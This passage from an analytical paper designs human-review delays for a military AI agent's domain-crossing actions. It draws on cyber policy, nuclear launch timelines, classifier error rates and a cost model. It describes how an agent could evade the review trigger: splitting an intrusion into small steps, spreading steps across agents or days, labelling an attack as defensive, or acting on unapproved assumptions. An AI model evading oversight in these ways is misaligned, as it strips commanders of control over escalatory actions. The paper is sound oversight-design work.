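The argument about delay resumed under President Biden, whose staff reviewed NSPM-13. One proposal would have given the State Department more say. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman and co-chair of the Solarium commission, objected that it would slow Cyber Command's response to increasingly sophisticated threats, according to SC Media's *Reduced DoD cyber oversight criticized*. He was particularly worried about other departments intervening during "the execution phase". In a separate statement published by WisPolitics, he argued that the speed of NSPM-13 helped to deter Russia. He supported this prediction about Russian behaviour with a general appeal to the war in Ukraine.

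NSPM-13 survived in some form. In December 2025, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* still described it as governing which agencies can launch cyber operations and how they get authorisation. Four unnamed people told the outlet that the second Trump administration planned to re-examine it, but the outcome is not publicly clear. In the national strategy it released in March 2026, the administration promised to use the government's "full suite" of defensive and offensive cyber operations, according to Skadden's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026).

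A newer memorandum shows that an administration keen on offensive operations may still want them approved in advance. On 12 August 2026 Trump allowed vetted private companies, under government control, to attack foreign criminal networks. Two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must coordinate and give written approval before a company acts. They cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law (Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026)). The law firm Wiley, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, sees many similarities to the approval process in NSPM-13. The limit on what the two officials may approve resembles PPD-20's threshold for significant consequences,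 except that under PPD-20 such cases went to the president.

Approval may no longer be the main constraint on military cyber operations. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports that Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's top civilian official for cyber policy, said in September 2026 that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply we have". Someone in her job would ask for more capabilities anyway, but she was describing a shortage of them, whereas critics of PPD-20 complained about the approval process. She also described using cyberattacks to deny an enemy its data in the lead-up to a physical fight, which commanders would probably authorise in advance.

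### Telling Congress afterwards

American law also requires the military to tell Congress about cyber operations, but this reporting is not a form of approval. Section 394 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, directs the defense secretary to conduct cyber operations "when appropriately authorized" but leaves the authorization to other rules, such as NSPM-13. The secretary must brief the congressional defense committees each quarter on the previous quarter's operations.

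The next section of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, Section 395, sets a shorter deadline. The secretary must notify the committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive" operation. Because the notice can come afterward, it gives Congress no chance to stop the operation, but knowing they will have to explain an attack two days later might still make officials more careful.

The definition of "sensitive" would help someone design a trigger. It covers offensive and defensive operations against a country or a foreign terrorist group with which the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities. The operation must also be rated medium or high on at least one of several risks, including collateral effects, political retaliation and unwanted detection, unless the secretary decides to report it anyway. Military staff assess the retaliation risk in the plan for the operation,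 before the attack. The same rating could start a deliberation window, but Congress used it only for reporting after the fact. A window should not exclude acknowledged hostilities, because the frigate's cyberattack would then go ahead without a delay in an open war, when the risk of spreading the conflict may be greatest. Congress would probably still hear about that attack, since section 396 of title 10 of the U.S. Code requires written notice within 48 hours whenever the military uses an approved cyber capability as a weapon, even in open war.

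### Launch on warning in minutes

Nuclear forces face much tighter deadlines. Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The United States keeps this option because Russia knows where its land-based missile silos are, and a large attack could destroy the missiles in them. However, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review stated that the country does not rely on launch on warning.

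A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. The other times below are rough estimates, consistent with how former launch officers and officials have publicly described the system.

| Minutes after the enemy's launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| About 1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rockets |
| 2 to 5 | Warning officers assess whether the attack is real |
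| 5 to 10 | Staff reach the president and brief them on the options |
| 10 to 20 | The president can decide |
| 20 to 25 | Officers verify and send the order, and crews launch |
| About 30 | Warheads begin to land |

That leaves the president around ten minutes, or less if anything goes wrong. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope. A missile from a submarine close to the coast could arrive in 15 minutes or less, which might leave no time to decide.

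The president's decision to launch silo-based missiles is an approval gate that cancels on expiry, because the missiles stay in their silos if the president does not decide. The deadline exists because an enemy strike could destroy the silos. Submarines at sea are hard to find, so their crews can wait for hours or days and still retaliate. A mandatory ten-minute delay would use up all the time available for launching the silo missiles but would hardly affect the submarines. Commanders may therefore gain more time to deliberate by protecting the force than by speeding up the briefing.

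### The Petrov false alarm

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had registered on the satellites as rocket flames.

Petrov later told interviewers that he had been far from certain. He thought an American first strike would involve many more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system because it was new. Ground-based radars, which would have detected real missiles only after several minutes, showed nothing. Relations between the superpowers were unusually bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

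The false alarm, its cause and Petrov's report are well documented, but the common claim that he prevented a nuclear war goes further than the evidence. He had no authority to launch anything. The Russian government has since argued that no single officer's report could have started a war, because a launch decision required confirmation from several systems. Both the government and Petrov's admirers have an interest in their own accounts, and nobody can know what the Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack.

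The few minutes mattered because Petrov had something to compare the alarm with. He expected a real attack to involve many more missiles, and the radars did not depend on the satellites. His reasoning about numbers was risky, since it would have led him to dismiss a real attack with five missiles. American officers also checked an alarm against other information in November 1979, when a training program made their computers show a massive Soviet attack. They contacted the sites that operated the satellites and radars and found no sign of missiles. A reviewer who spends ten minutes looking only at the data that misled the agent has nothing independent to compare it with.

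### De-alerting

Some reformers want to avoid such hurried decisions by de-alerting the weapons, which means physically changing them so that nobody can launch them quickly. Crews can remove warheads from missiles and store them elsewhere, take out parts of the guidance system, or open a switch in each silo to prevent the rocket motor from igniting. People then have to travel to the missiles and undo this work before a launch, which takes time no matter who gives the order.

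The clearest precedent dates from the autumn of 1991, when George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert and stood down 450 Minuteman II missiles that were due for elimination under an arms treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev responded by taking about 500 Soviet missiles off alert. Agreement was easier because both leaders valued this readiness less than they once had. The United States and Russia did not extend the practice to the rest of their land-based missiles.

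In 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin made a much weaker agreement, promising to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries. Crews could restore the old targets within minutes at most, and neither side could check what the other's computers contained. The promise reduced the danger from an accidental launch of a single missile but added almost no time for deliberation.

The main objection to de-alerting is that it could make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose two rivals have both stored their warheads, and one begins to put them back because it fears an attack. The other sees trucks moving the warheads, suspects a first strike, and starts to re-arm too. Whichever side finishes first will briefly have usable missiles while its opponent has none. Both sides would therefore have a reason to hurry, and the side that finishes first might have a reason to fire. The Trump administration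 made a version of this argument in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which warned that de-alerted missiles would be vulnerable and that the United States would have to rush to re-alert them in a crisis.

Supporters of de-alerting reply that returning to alert first would bring little benefit if both sides kept some submarines safe at sea, because the slower side could still retaliate. They also propose inspections, and de-alerting steps that both countries would need about the same time to reverse, so that neither could secretly get far ahead. A race to return to alert that takes days would give leaders more chances to talk than a warning that gives them ten minutes. Critics answer that submarines would be hard to inspect and that a country might cheat.

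The objection is convincing against de-alerting every weapon at once. It is much less convincing against de-alerting only the silo missiles of a country with submarines at sea, because those missiles create most of the pressure to launch early. Both sides are reasoning from theory, since nobody has observed two de-alerted nuclear powers in a serious crisis. De-alerting reduces the risk from a false alarm on an ordinary day, but its critics worry mainly about what happens after a crisis has begun.

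A deliberation window has a similar problem, because switching off the delay when a crisis starts resembles re-alerting. Outsiders would not see the software change, so it would be less likely to provoke a race, but the opponent could also never count on the delay being there. Keeping the window on throughout the crisis avoids the problem, provided the force can defend itself in the meantime.

### Why some delays lasted

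PPD-20 and the removal of warheads from missiles both imposed binding limits without relying on a timer. Under PPD-20, a unit that wanted to attack needed approval from outside the unit. When warheads are kept off their missiles, crews have to physically reattach them before they can launch a nuclear strike.

Most of the ways around PPD-20 came from its definitions. It treated hacking and jamming differently even when they had the same effect, and it let the department that proposed an operation judge how serious the consequences would be. The definition of a domain crossing avoids the first problem because it covers effects as well as means. A rule could address the second by giving that judgement to an official who is not responsible for the operation's success. Pre-approved operations are harder to deal with, but the approval could at least specify the targets and effects it covers and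 expire after a set period.

PPD-20 lasted less than six years, and one president could end it without a vote in Congress. A law would be harder to remove, though people who dislike a delay can also weaken it by widening the exemptions. The directive was probably easier to attack because it set no time limit. Officials could call the review endless, and its defenders had no published record to rebut them. A deliberation window of known length would give critics less to attack. The force could also log each proposal, how long the review took, whether the reviewer changed or rejected it, and what was lost by waiting. If a commander then asked for a shorter window, the people deciding would have more evidence than officials' recollections.

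## Defining which actions trigger the delay

The trigger has to separate domain crossings from the other actions an agent proposes. A designer can test for a crossing by looking at where the acting platform is (the ship, aircraft, satellite or base that carries out the action), where the target is, where the effects fall, or whose authority covers the action. These four tests often give the same answer, but they can give very different answers for an attack on a satellite's ground station.

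Suppose the frigate's agent discovers that the missile battery on the coast gets its targeting data through a military communications satellite. The satellite's ground station, an antenna and a building of computers that route its traffic, is a few miles inland. The agent proposes a cyberattack to shut the station down. This would not damage the satellite, but its users would lose their connection. The captain's orders still cover only fighting at sea and in the air above it.

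### Four tests of one attack

Under the platform test, no window starts, because the frigate is at sea and commanders have authorised it to fight there. The result would be the same if the agent proposed to shut down a hospital. Manzo (2012), in *Deterrence and Escalation in Cross-domain Operations*, describes a version that compares the attacker's platform with the target's. In that version, a cruise missile that hits a ship crosses domains if it came from an aircraft but not if it came from another ship. Manzo points out that neither attack is inherently more dangerous, so this version would needlessly interrupt a lot of ordinary fighting.

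The target test does start a window, since the station is on land. But people who agree on the station's location can still disagree about its domain. US Space Command's area of responsibility begins 100 kilometres above sea level, according to Breaking Defense's *New joint force space doctrine clarifies Space Command's offensive, defensive ops* (2023). In Via Satellite's *Space Force, NATO Commanders Share Threat Perspectives* (2026), a Space Force general describes his area of interest as running from there "out to infinity". By that boundary, the station is not in space. Yet the U.S. Space Force's *Space Warfighting* (2025) divides every space system into an orbital part, a part on Earth and the links between them, and counts a strike on an antenna or control facility as a counterspace operation. The choice of domain affects who reviews the proposal. An officer responsible for land operations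 might know which troops guard the station but not who uses the satellite.

Under the effects test, the effect on the satellite counts however doctrine classifies the station. The battery loses its data, the satellite can no longer function as intended, and ships and aircraft far from the convoy may lose contact with their headquarters. Manzo's effects-based definition covers only intended consequences outside the target's domain, which is too narrow for a trigger because the agent intends only to stop the missiles. The test must also include effects that planners could reasonably foresee.

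The authority test starts a window unless an order from someone entitled to give it covers the attack. The captain has no such order, which in the American system would probably have to come from well above the ship. The U.S. Space Force's *USSF defines path to space superiority in first Warfighting framework* says the service's personnel may conduct counterspace operations at the direction of combatant commanders, the senior officers who run operations for a whole region or function.

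Now suppose that commanders widen the captain's orders because of the missile battery.

| Test | Orders cover sea and air only | Orders also cover military targets on the coast, including by cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | No window | No window |
| Target | Window | No window |
| Effects | Window | Window, because the satellite's distant users lose service |
| Authority | Window | No window, if the captain reads the order literally |

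Under the broader orders, only the effects test delays the attack for review. The commanders were thinking about missiles and may never have considered whether to cut off a satellite that serves the opponent's forces a thousand miles away.

Only the authority test would catch some cases. If the agent copies passwords from the station's computers, nothing stops working, but the captain may have no authority to enter those computers. A sound trigger therefore combines the two tests, starting the window if any foreseeable effect falls in a domain that the orders do not cover, or if no current order covers the action, including its means and target.

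Manzo objects to relying on domains. Attacks in space and cyberspace range from a tap on the shoulder to a fist in the face, as he puts it, so knowing that an attack enters a new domain isn't enough to tell how serious it is. He wants to judge escalation by real-world effects, but his own example shows how hard that can be. In it, China jams American satellites during a crisis, and the United States responds with a cyberattack that scrambles China's satellite-tracking data. The response looks proportionate because it destroys nothing and affects only systems that China is already using against the United States. But it also opens a new domain, and Chinese officials might fear that the networks they use for domestic security are next. Experts can argue either side even with plenty of time, so software is unlikely to settle the question in seconds. The trigger should therefore establish only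 where the effects fall, and the reviewer should judge how serious they are.

### Predicting effects and checking authority

Software can find a platform's position from its navigation system and a target's position from a map. To predict the effects of shutting down a ground station, it needs data on who depends on the station, and the opponent keeps much of that secret. It also needs orders in a format it can compare with a proposed action. Orders are usually prose, and the relevant one may be an hour old or in another command's files. Commanders could make the comparison easier by completing a form for each operation that lists the authorised domains, means, targets and effects, with an expiry time. The software would then treat anything missing from the form as unauthorised.

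An attack's effects can spread well beyond its intended targets. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disrupted the KA-SAT satellite internet service. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the attackers entered the network's management system through a misconfigured remote-access device and sent commands that overwrote data in customers' modems. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe lost their connection. Viasat, which owned the satellite, found no evidence of harm to the satellite or its supporting ground infrastructure.

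The German wind turbine company Enercon told The Stack that it lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines. An effects test would have caught this only if someone had already known that German wind farms used the same service as customers in Ukraine. Even after the attack, accounts of the damage differ. Viasat says the attack did not affect the government users it managed directly, while NATO CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* includes modems used by Ukrainian military and government agencies among the losses. Both can be right if those agencies bought the consumer service through a distributor.

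Satellites that serve several purposes make prediction even harder. Arie notes in *New Domains and Nuclear Weapons Systems* that many satellites in the American nuclear command system also support conventional operations. The Space Force suggests putting tactical and strategic communications on separate satellites, which would make the trigger easier to apply, but an attacker cannot count on its opponent having done so. Given the danger of entanglement, the trigger should treat a military communications satellite as having a nuclear role until someone with good intelligence has ruled it out.

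The agent may also be wrong about who is responsible for an attack. Suppose the frigate's satellite link fails and the agent blames jamming from the ground station. Arie points out that deliberate jamming is hard to tell from ordinary interference. If the captain's orders allow a response to a hostile act, the authority for the cyberattack depends on the agent's guess.

Exempting defensive actions would make this problem worse. The U.S. Space Force acknowledges that an attack on an anti-satellite weapon can count as either offensive or defensive, so an agent could avoid the window by calling its proposal a counterattack. The window should start unless a person or an independent sensor has confirmed the source of the interference.

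A target's ownership needs a similar check, because orders to attack one country's forces do not cover a station owned by a company in another country. The White House directive PPD-20 required agencies to make "all reasonable efforts" to identify a target's owner and location and the people an operation could affect. A designer could require the agent to include this information in every proposal, and have the deliberation window start if any of it is missing.

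### Small steps that add up

An agent can cross a domain boundary without proposing any single action that looks like a crossing. It might begin by recording a ground station's radio signals, then scan its network, log in to read a configuration file and leave a hidden program so that it can return. A single command would then shut the station down. The KA-SAT attackers followed a similar path, and their last step used legitimate management commands of the kind the network's own staff would send.

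Manzo observes that spying on a computer and attacking it use similar technology but differ in their goals and effects. PPD-20 left room for confusion because it classed the steps needed for spying, such as hiding an intrusion, as intelligence collection even if they altered the target's computers. By contrast, the U.S. Code includes "associated preparatory actions" in its definition of clandestine military operations in cyberspace. This definition treats preparation as part of the operation it serves, as a trigger for the delay needs to do, although it was not written for deliberation windows.

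Effects can also accumulate. Suppose the fleet commander lets the frigate interrupt the station's traffic for up to a minute at a time, and the agent interrupts it for 50 seconds, twelve times in fifteen minutes. Each interruption is within the limit, but the satellite's users lose service for ten of those minutes.

A cumulative test would compare the combined effects of the proposed step and all earlier steps with what the operation is authorised to do. The window would start if those effects exceeded the authorisation, or if the proposed step would leave the agent one command away from an unauthorised effect. In the ground-station case, installing the hidden program would meet the second condition. If the window started only at the final command, the intrusion itself would go unreviewed.

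The record of steps has to follow the target and the operation, because if it followed each agent separately, five agents could take one step each without triggering a deliberation window. It also should not reset every midnight, or an agent could spread the steps over several days. But a long operation accumulates many harmless steps, and eventually almost any new step would push the total over the limit. The count should therefore restart once a reviewer has approved the total so far.

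### False alarms and misses

A classifier, a program that sorts proposals into crossings and non-crossings, will miss some crossings and wrongly flag some non-crossings. Suppose agents propose 1,000 actions, of which 20 are true crossings. The classifier catches 19 of the crossings (95%) and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 actions (5%).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True crossings | 19 | 1 | 20 |
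| Other actions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All proposals | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 alerts, or 28%, are correct. The classifier is fairly accurate, but non-crossings are so common that false alerts outnumber correct ones even at a small error rate. If agents behaved better and crossings became ten times rarer, only about one alert in 27 would be correct at the same error rates.

So many false alerts would encourage reviewers to approve by habit, especially as many of the true crossings would also deserve approval. With a ten-minute window, the 49 false alerts would add more than eight hours of unnecessary waiting, and commanders could reasonably complain. The missed crossing would go ahead without review unless another safeguard caught it.

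An alert can also mislead reviewers about what is wrong. The introduction to the roundtable *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) recounts that during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a bear at the perimeter of a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, set off alarms at bases across the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling the start of a war. An officer recognised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. An alert for a domain crossing should therefore name the effect or missing authority that triggered the alert, so that the reviewer can check that claim first.

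The designer can reduce false alarms by making the classifier less sensitive. Suppose a stricter setting catches 80% of the crossings and wrongly flags only 1% of the other actions, giving 16 correct alerts, about 10 false ones and four misses. The original setting catches three more crossings but produces 39 more false alerts, or 13 for each extra crossing. If each false alert causes a ten-minute delay, the original setting is better when an unreviewed crossing is worse than 130 minutes of unnecessary delay. That seems likely for an action against a satellite with a possible nuclear role, but is harder to judge for a brief interruption to a supply depot's network.

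In practice, nobody would know the error rates this precisely. A classifier that caught 19 of 20 crossings in a test could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. Real examples are also scarce. The roundtable's introduction notes that cyberattacks become public only sporadically, presumably when their effects are spectacular, so the known cases probably differ from routine operations. A classifier trained on them might recognise another attack like the one on KA-SAT but miss a slow series of small interruptions.

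### Lists of protected targets

A fixed list of protected targets avoids some of the errors a classifier would make. Any proposal to act against a listed target would start a deliberation window, whatever the classifier's output. Missile-warning satellites, nuclear command centres and the ground stations that serve them are obvious candidates. A list works better than a classifier when there are few targets, they can be identified in advance, and missing one could be disastrous. Officers can also read and debate a list before a war, which is difficult with a classifier's internal calculations.

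According to the Space Force, military planners already draw up a list of validated targets before hostilities begin and keep updating it. They could use the same intelligence to identify which targets need a review before an attack.

A list can miss an attack on the same service by another route. The commands in the KA-SAT attack went to customers' modems, so a list that named only the satellite and its ground station might not have triggered the delay. Lists also go out of date. The Space Force describes moving military or commercial customers from one satellite to another as a form of manoeuvre, and an opponent could do the same with its nuclear communications overnight. A list should therefore name functions as well as objects, for example "any system that carries orders to nuclear forces", but someone then has to identify the systems that perform those functions.

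For the frigate, the most practical arrangement is to use both the list and the classifier. If the ground station is on the list, the window starts without any prediction. If it is not, the classifier compares the likely effects with the captain's orders, and the window also starts if the satellite's users are unknown.

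## Setting the length of the delay

Once a deliberation window starts, reviewers need enough time to find out whether the proposal is a mistake. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants US law to guarantee reviewers at least five seconds for lethal engagements. A domain crossing needs much longer, because reviewers have to consult people and sources outside the room. How much longer depends on how many more errors they would catch with the extra time and what the force would lose by waiting.

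### The five-second proposal

The group published its proposal in April 2026. According to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a shorter defence of the idea from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the five seconds would run from a machine's recommendation to use lethal force to the engagement, and the rule would cover attacks on people and platforms. The Pentagon's 2023 directive does not require a human in the loop for individual uses of force, according to a War on the Rocks article by someone who helped revise it. Under the proposal, a weapon would need an exclusion or a waiver to attack without human approval.

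The delay would not apply to systems that shoot at incoming munitions. Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles, destroy rockets and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds, and other systems intercept artillery and mortar rounds within seconds. A person could not make a decision in that time. On other missions, a commander could waive the delay when necessary but would have to notify Congress, much as existing rules require for cyber operations and covert action.

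The five-second delay is a compromise. The group argues that people need at least three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, and that a delay of around ten seconds can have real drawbacks.

The paper concedes that a five-second delay would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian weapons that fire at machine speed. But it argues that American systems already cope with slow communications, and that even fast systems such as Aegis and Patriot give their supervisors a few seconds to intervene. It calls five seconds "a floor, not a ceiling", so commanders could require more time when an action is hard to reverse, many civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous. A cyberattack on a city's power grid would surely justify a longer delay.

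### Evidence from drivers

The figures of three and seven seconds come from research on drivers taking back control of automated cars. The group uses drivers as a stand-in for weapon operators because little research exists on the operators themselves.

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people 24 animated clips each of motorway traffic. Each clip lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was moving slower than, faster than or at the same speed as their own car.

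Longer clips led to better plans, but errors in the number of cars levelled off at about seven seconds and errors in their positions at about twelve. Participants were still getting better at judging speeds at 20 seconds, the longest time tested. Seven seconds is therefore a fair estimate of how long people need to count the cars, but it is too short for judging how they are moving, which is what an operator has to do when deciding whether a boat is closing on a convoy.

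The evidence for three seconds is weaker. In a pilot study, seven people watched similar clips and pressed a key when they felt ready to take over safely. Twelve seconds was generally enough, and the minimum was three. In the main experiment, people stopped improving at placing cars in the correct lane after three seconds. Neither result shows that three seconds is the threshold for sound judgement, and none of the clips lasted five seconds.

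The participants also had an easier task than most drivers, because they had nothing else to do, they made no driving decisions, and the cars never changed lane or speed. Lu and colleagues warn that their results may underestimate the time people need, and conclude that no single figure suits every traffic situation. They also describe driving-simulator research with longer times. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds, and found that drivers needed at least 8 seconds to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as people who had been driving all along. Other experiments suggest that drivers can take 20 or even 40 seconds to steady the car fully. A follow-up paper, *Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020), cites about 7 seconds for visually distracted drivers to regain awareness.

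These drivers could trust what they saw. A weapon operator also has to judge whether the machine has identified the target correctly and whether the enemy is trying to deceive it. This probably adds time to the decision, but motorway research can't show how much.

On the clips, participants who thought they had enough time did not perform reliably better than those who thought they had too little. A reviewer's feeling of readiness is therefore a poor reason to shorten the window.

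### Ten-second-old positions

The ten-second limit comes from a Canadian military experiment that did not study review time. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), 24 volunteers guarded a checkpoint in a modified video game. They could call up a map that marked friendly soldiers with blue dots. In two of the four rounds, the dots showed where those soldiers had been ten seconds earlier. The players still shot more than 90% of the enemies, but they shot friendly soldiers significantly more often.

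The players in Bryant and Smith's study had information that was ten seconds old, but they could fire whenever they liked, so the result does not show that a ten-second pause before firing does harm. Bryant and Smith call their choice of ten seconds "somewhat arbitrary", and they tested no other lag. They also note that tracking systems in the field typically lag by several minutes.

However, the experiment also gives a reason for caution about longer windows, because the players made just as many mistakes when they knew about the lag. A reviewer who approves an attack after half an hour, using the map from the original proposal, could make the same kind of mistake, and a label showing the map's age may not help. The system should refresh the information shortly before the decision, and the review should restart if something important has changed.

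### What five seconds can achieve

The proposal's five-second delay is also hard to reconcile with its own evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that manual control becomes meaningless in engagements of ten seconds or less, such as the one in which an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, because the operator cannot assess the recommendation and override it in that time.

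A partial answer is that the law would reserve five seconds for the decision, whereas the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds from detection to impact and could not spend all of it thinking. The group also describes time as "necessary but insufficient", since operators need training, a display that explains the recommendation and commanders who expect them to question it. As a minimum safeguard, the proposal is reasonable. It would prevent approvals made too quickly for anyone to have considered them, but it would not ensure that operators use the time to think.

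Reports from military targeting suggest that a short review may check very little. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which relies on reports by Human Rights Watch and others, officers approved the output of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, four times the proposed minimum. They mainly confirmed one demographic characteristic of the target and did not examine how the system had classified the target.

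An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) questions whether human judgement belongs in the last few seconds before an attack. In its example, a commander authorises an autonomous system to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour, within set boundaries and with procedures for aborting. Someone who has been awake for 18 hours and is under fire may add little by clicking "approve" at the end. This is a good objection to a compulsory delay before an attack the commander has already thought through, but it doesn't apply to a domain crossing, which by definition the commander's orders did not cover.

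### Building a length from the steps

If the frigate's agent proposes a cyberattack on the coastal radar, nobody on the bridge can see what else the radar's network does, whereas a person deciding whether to fire at a boat can look at it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what people need to intervene effectively: authority, relevant expertise, willingness to act, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with other overseers. One officer on a ship at night will rarely have all of these, and much of the window will therefore be spent contacting other people.

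The table gives invented times for each step. A navy would replace them with times from rehearsals.

| Step | Minutes | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| The duty officer reads the proposal and the reason for the alert | 2 | The alert |
| An intelligence officer checks the radar's role using a source the agent did not use | 8 | The duty officer's reading |
| Cyber command checks whether it is already working in the network | 5 | The duty officer's reading |
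| Staff reach the officer who can authorise the attack | 4 | The duty officer's reading |
| A legal adviser assesses the target and the likely effects | 4 | The intelligence check |
| The authorising officer questions the others and decides | 5 | All the other steps |

The steps would take 28 minutes if done one after another, but several can happen at the same time. The review therefore takes 19 minutes, the length of the longest sequence of steps that must happen in order: reading the proposal, checking the intelligence, getting legal advice and deciding. The legal adviser has to wait for the intelligence check because the advice may depend on details such as whether civilian air traffic controllers use the same radar.

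Finding the authorising officer faster would save no time in this example, because the legal advice would still arrive later. Preparing a file on the radar before the convoy sailed would help. If the file cut the intelligence check from eight minutes to two, the whole review would take 13 minutes. If the missile battery's next salvo left only 15 minutes for review, as in the earlier example, a full review would be possible with the file, but without it the commander would have to protect the convoy in some other way.

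The window also needs to allow extra time for slow reviews. If half of all rehearsed reviews take longer than 19 minutes, a 19-minute window that cancels proposals on expiry would throw out half of them, including sound ones, before anyone had decided. The designer could make the window long enough for nine reviews in ten to finish, or let the authorising officer extend it briefly.

Contact with the opponent is harder to fit into the window. Someone has to write a message, translate it and get it to an official who can answer, and the answer may take hours or never come. Contact could be worth the wait before jamming a satellite that may serve nuclear forces, although the opponent could also use the warning to protect the satellite. The standard window should therefore exclude time for contact, but the reviewer should have the power to add it.

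Meanwhile, the agent should not act as if it already had approval. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026) warns that software agents may build later decisions on assumptions that nobody has checked, which makes mistakes harder to correct. For example, the agent might propose moving the convoy closer to the coast because it expects the cyberattack to disable the radar. If the convoy moved and the reviewer then rejected the cyberattack, the ships would be in range of a working missile battery. Any proposal that depends on the cyberattack should wait until the reviewer has decided whether to approve the attack.

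### Weighing errors against lost time

The steps show how long a review takes, but not whether it is worth the wait. A simple calculation can compare the errors a longer window would catch with the value lost by waiting longer.

Let *w* be the length of the window and *p* the probability that a proposal is an error. *H* is the harm if an erroneous action goes ahead, and *V* is the value of a correct action taken at once. The function d(*w*) gives the probability that reviewers detect an error within the window, and l(*w*) gives the share of a correct action's value that the wait destroys. The expected cost of a window is then

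C(*w*) = *p*·*H*·(1 − d(*w*)) + (1 − *p*)·*V*·l(*w*)

The first part of the sum is the harm from errors that reviewers miss, which falls as the window gets longer. The other part is the value lost by delaying correct actions, which rises. The total is lowest when one more minute saves exactly as much harm as it costs in lost value, so the designer should choose the *w* for which

*p*·*H*·d′(*w*) = (1 − *p*)·*V*·l′(*w*)

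where d′ and l′ are the rates at which d and l increase with each extra minute.

Suppose that 2% of proposals are errors (*p* = 0.02), that an error does 1,000 units of harm and that a correct action is worth 10. Reviewers detect errors quickly at first and then more slowly, with d(*w*) = 1 − exp(−*w*/10), so they find about 63% of them in the first ten minutes. A correct action loses its value steadily over two hours, so l(*w*) = *w*/120. All of these values are hypothetical. The rule then becomes

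2·exp(−*w*/10) = 9.8/120

which gives a window of about 32 minutes.

| Window (minutes) | Harm from missed errors | Value lost by waiting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 32 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 60 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 120 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

Any window between 25 and 40 minutes works almost as well here as the best one, but having a review at all matters a great deal. Correct actions are worth 9.8 units on average (98% of 10), while an unchecked error loses 20, so a force that always acted immediately would do itself more harm than good. With a 32-minute window, it would have a net gain of about 6 units.

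Now suppose the action is to intercept an incoming missile. A correct action is worth 1,000 units at first and loses that value steadily over 30 seconds. At the start of the window, waiting prevents 2 units of harm a minute but destroys 1,960 units of value a minute, so the best window is zero. Waiting the full 30 seconds would catch only about 5% of the errors, which would prevent roughly one unit of harm and destroy 980 units of value.

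The condition can mislead a designer who looks only at the next minute. If the 30-second deadline remains but a correct action is again worth only 10 units, the condition still gives a window of zero. Acting immediately would then cause 20 units of expected harm for 9.8 units of benefit, so the agent should not take the action at all. The designer therefore also has to check that the action is worth taking after the delay the condition gives.

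Another assumption is that the action loses value steadily as it is delayed. If the action would work equally well at any moment before the deadline, a reviewer can use all the time until then without reducing its value.

### How far the guesses matter

Nobody knows *p* or *H* for a real agent, and the recommended window depends heavily on both. The next table varies them and keeps the other values from the 32-minute example.

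| | *H* = 100 | *H* = 1,000 | *H* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.002 | 0 minutes | 9 minutes | 32 minutes |
| *p* = 0.02 | 9 minutes | 32 minutes | 55 minutes |
| *p* = 0.2 | 34 minutes | 57 minutes | 80 minutes |

Multiplying either *p* or *H* by ten adds roughly 23 minutes to the best window, and doubling either adds about seven. Testing would narrow the range for *p* slowly. If experts examined 100 of the agent's proposals and found two errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, and the best window from about 9 to 45 minutes. *H* is harder to estimate, because for some targets it includes a small chance of nuclear war, which no test can measure.

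The detection curve matters as much as either of them. In the formula, reviewers start finding errors immediately and would eventually find them all. In the step-by-step estimate, they learn almost nothing until the intelligence officer reports after ten minutes, so an eight-minute window would delay the action and catch very few errors. Reviewers may also never find some errors, however long they look. If they could never detect more than half of the errors, the rule would give a window of about 25 minutes, but the action would still do more harm than good on average. The force would then need better intelligence or a better agent before allowing the action.

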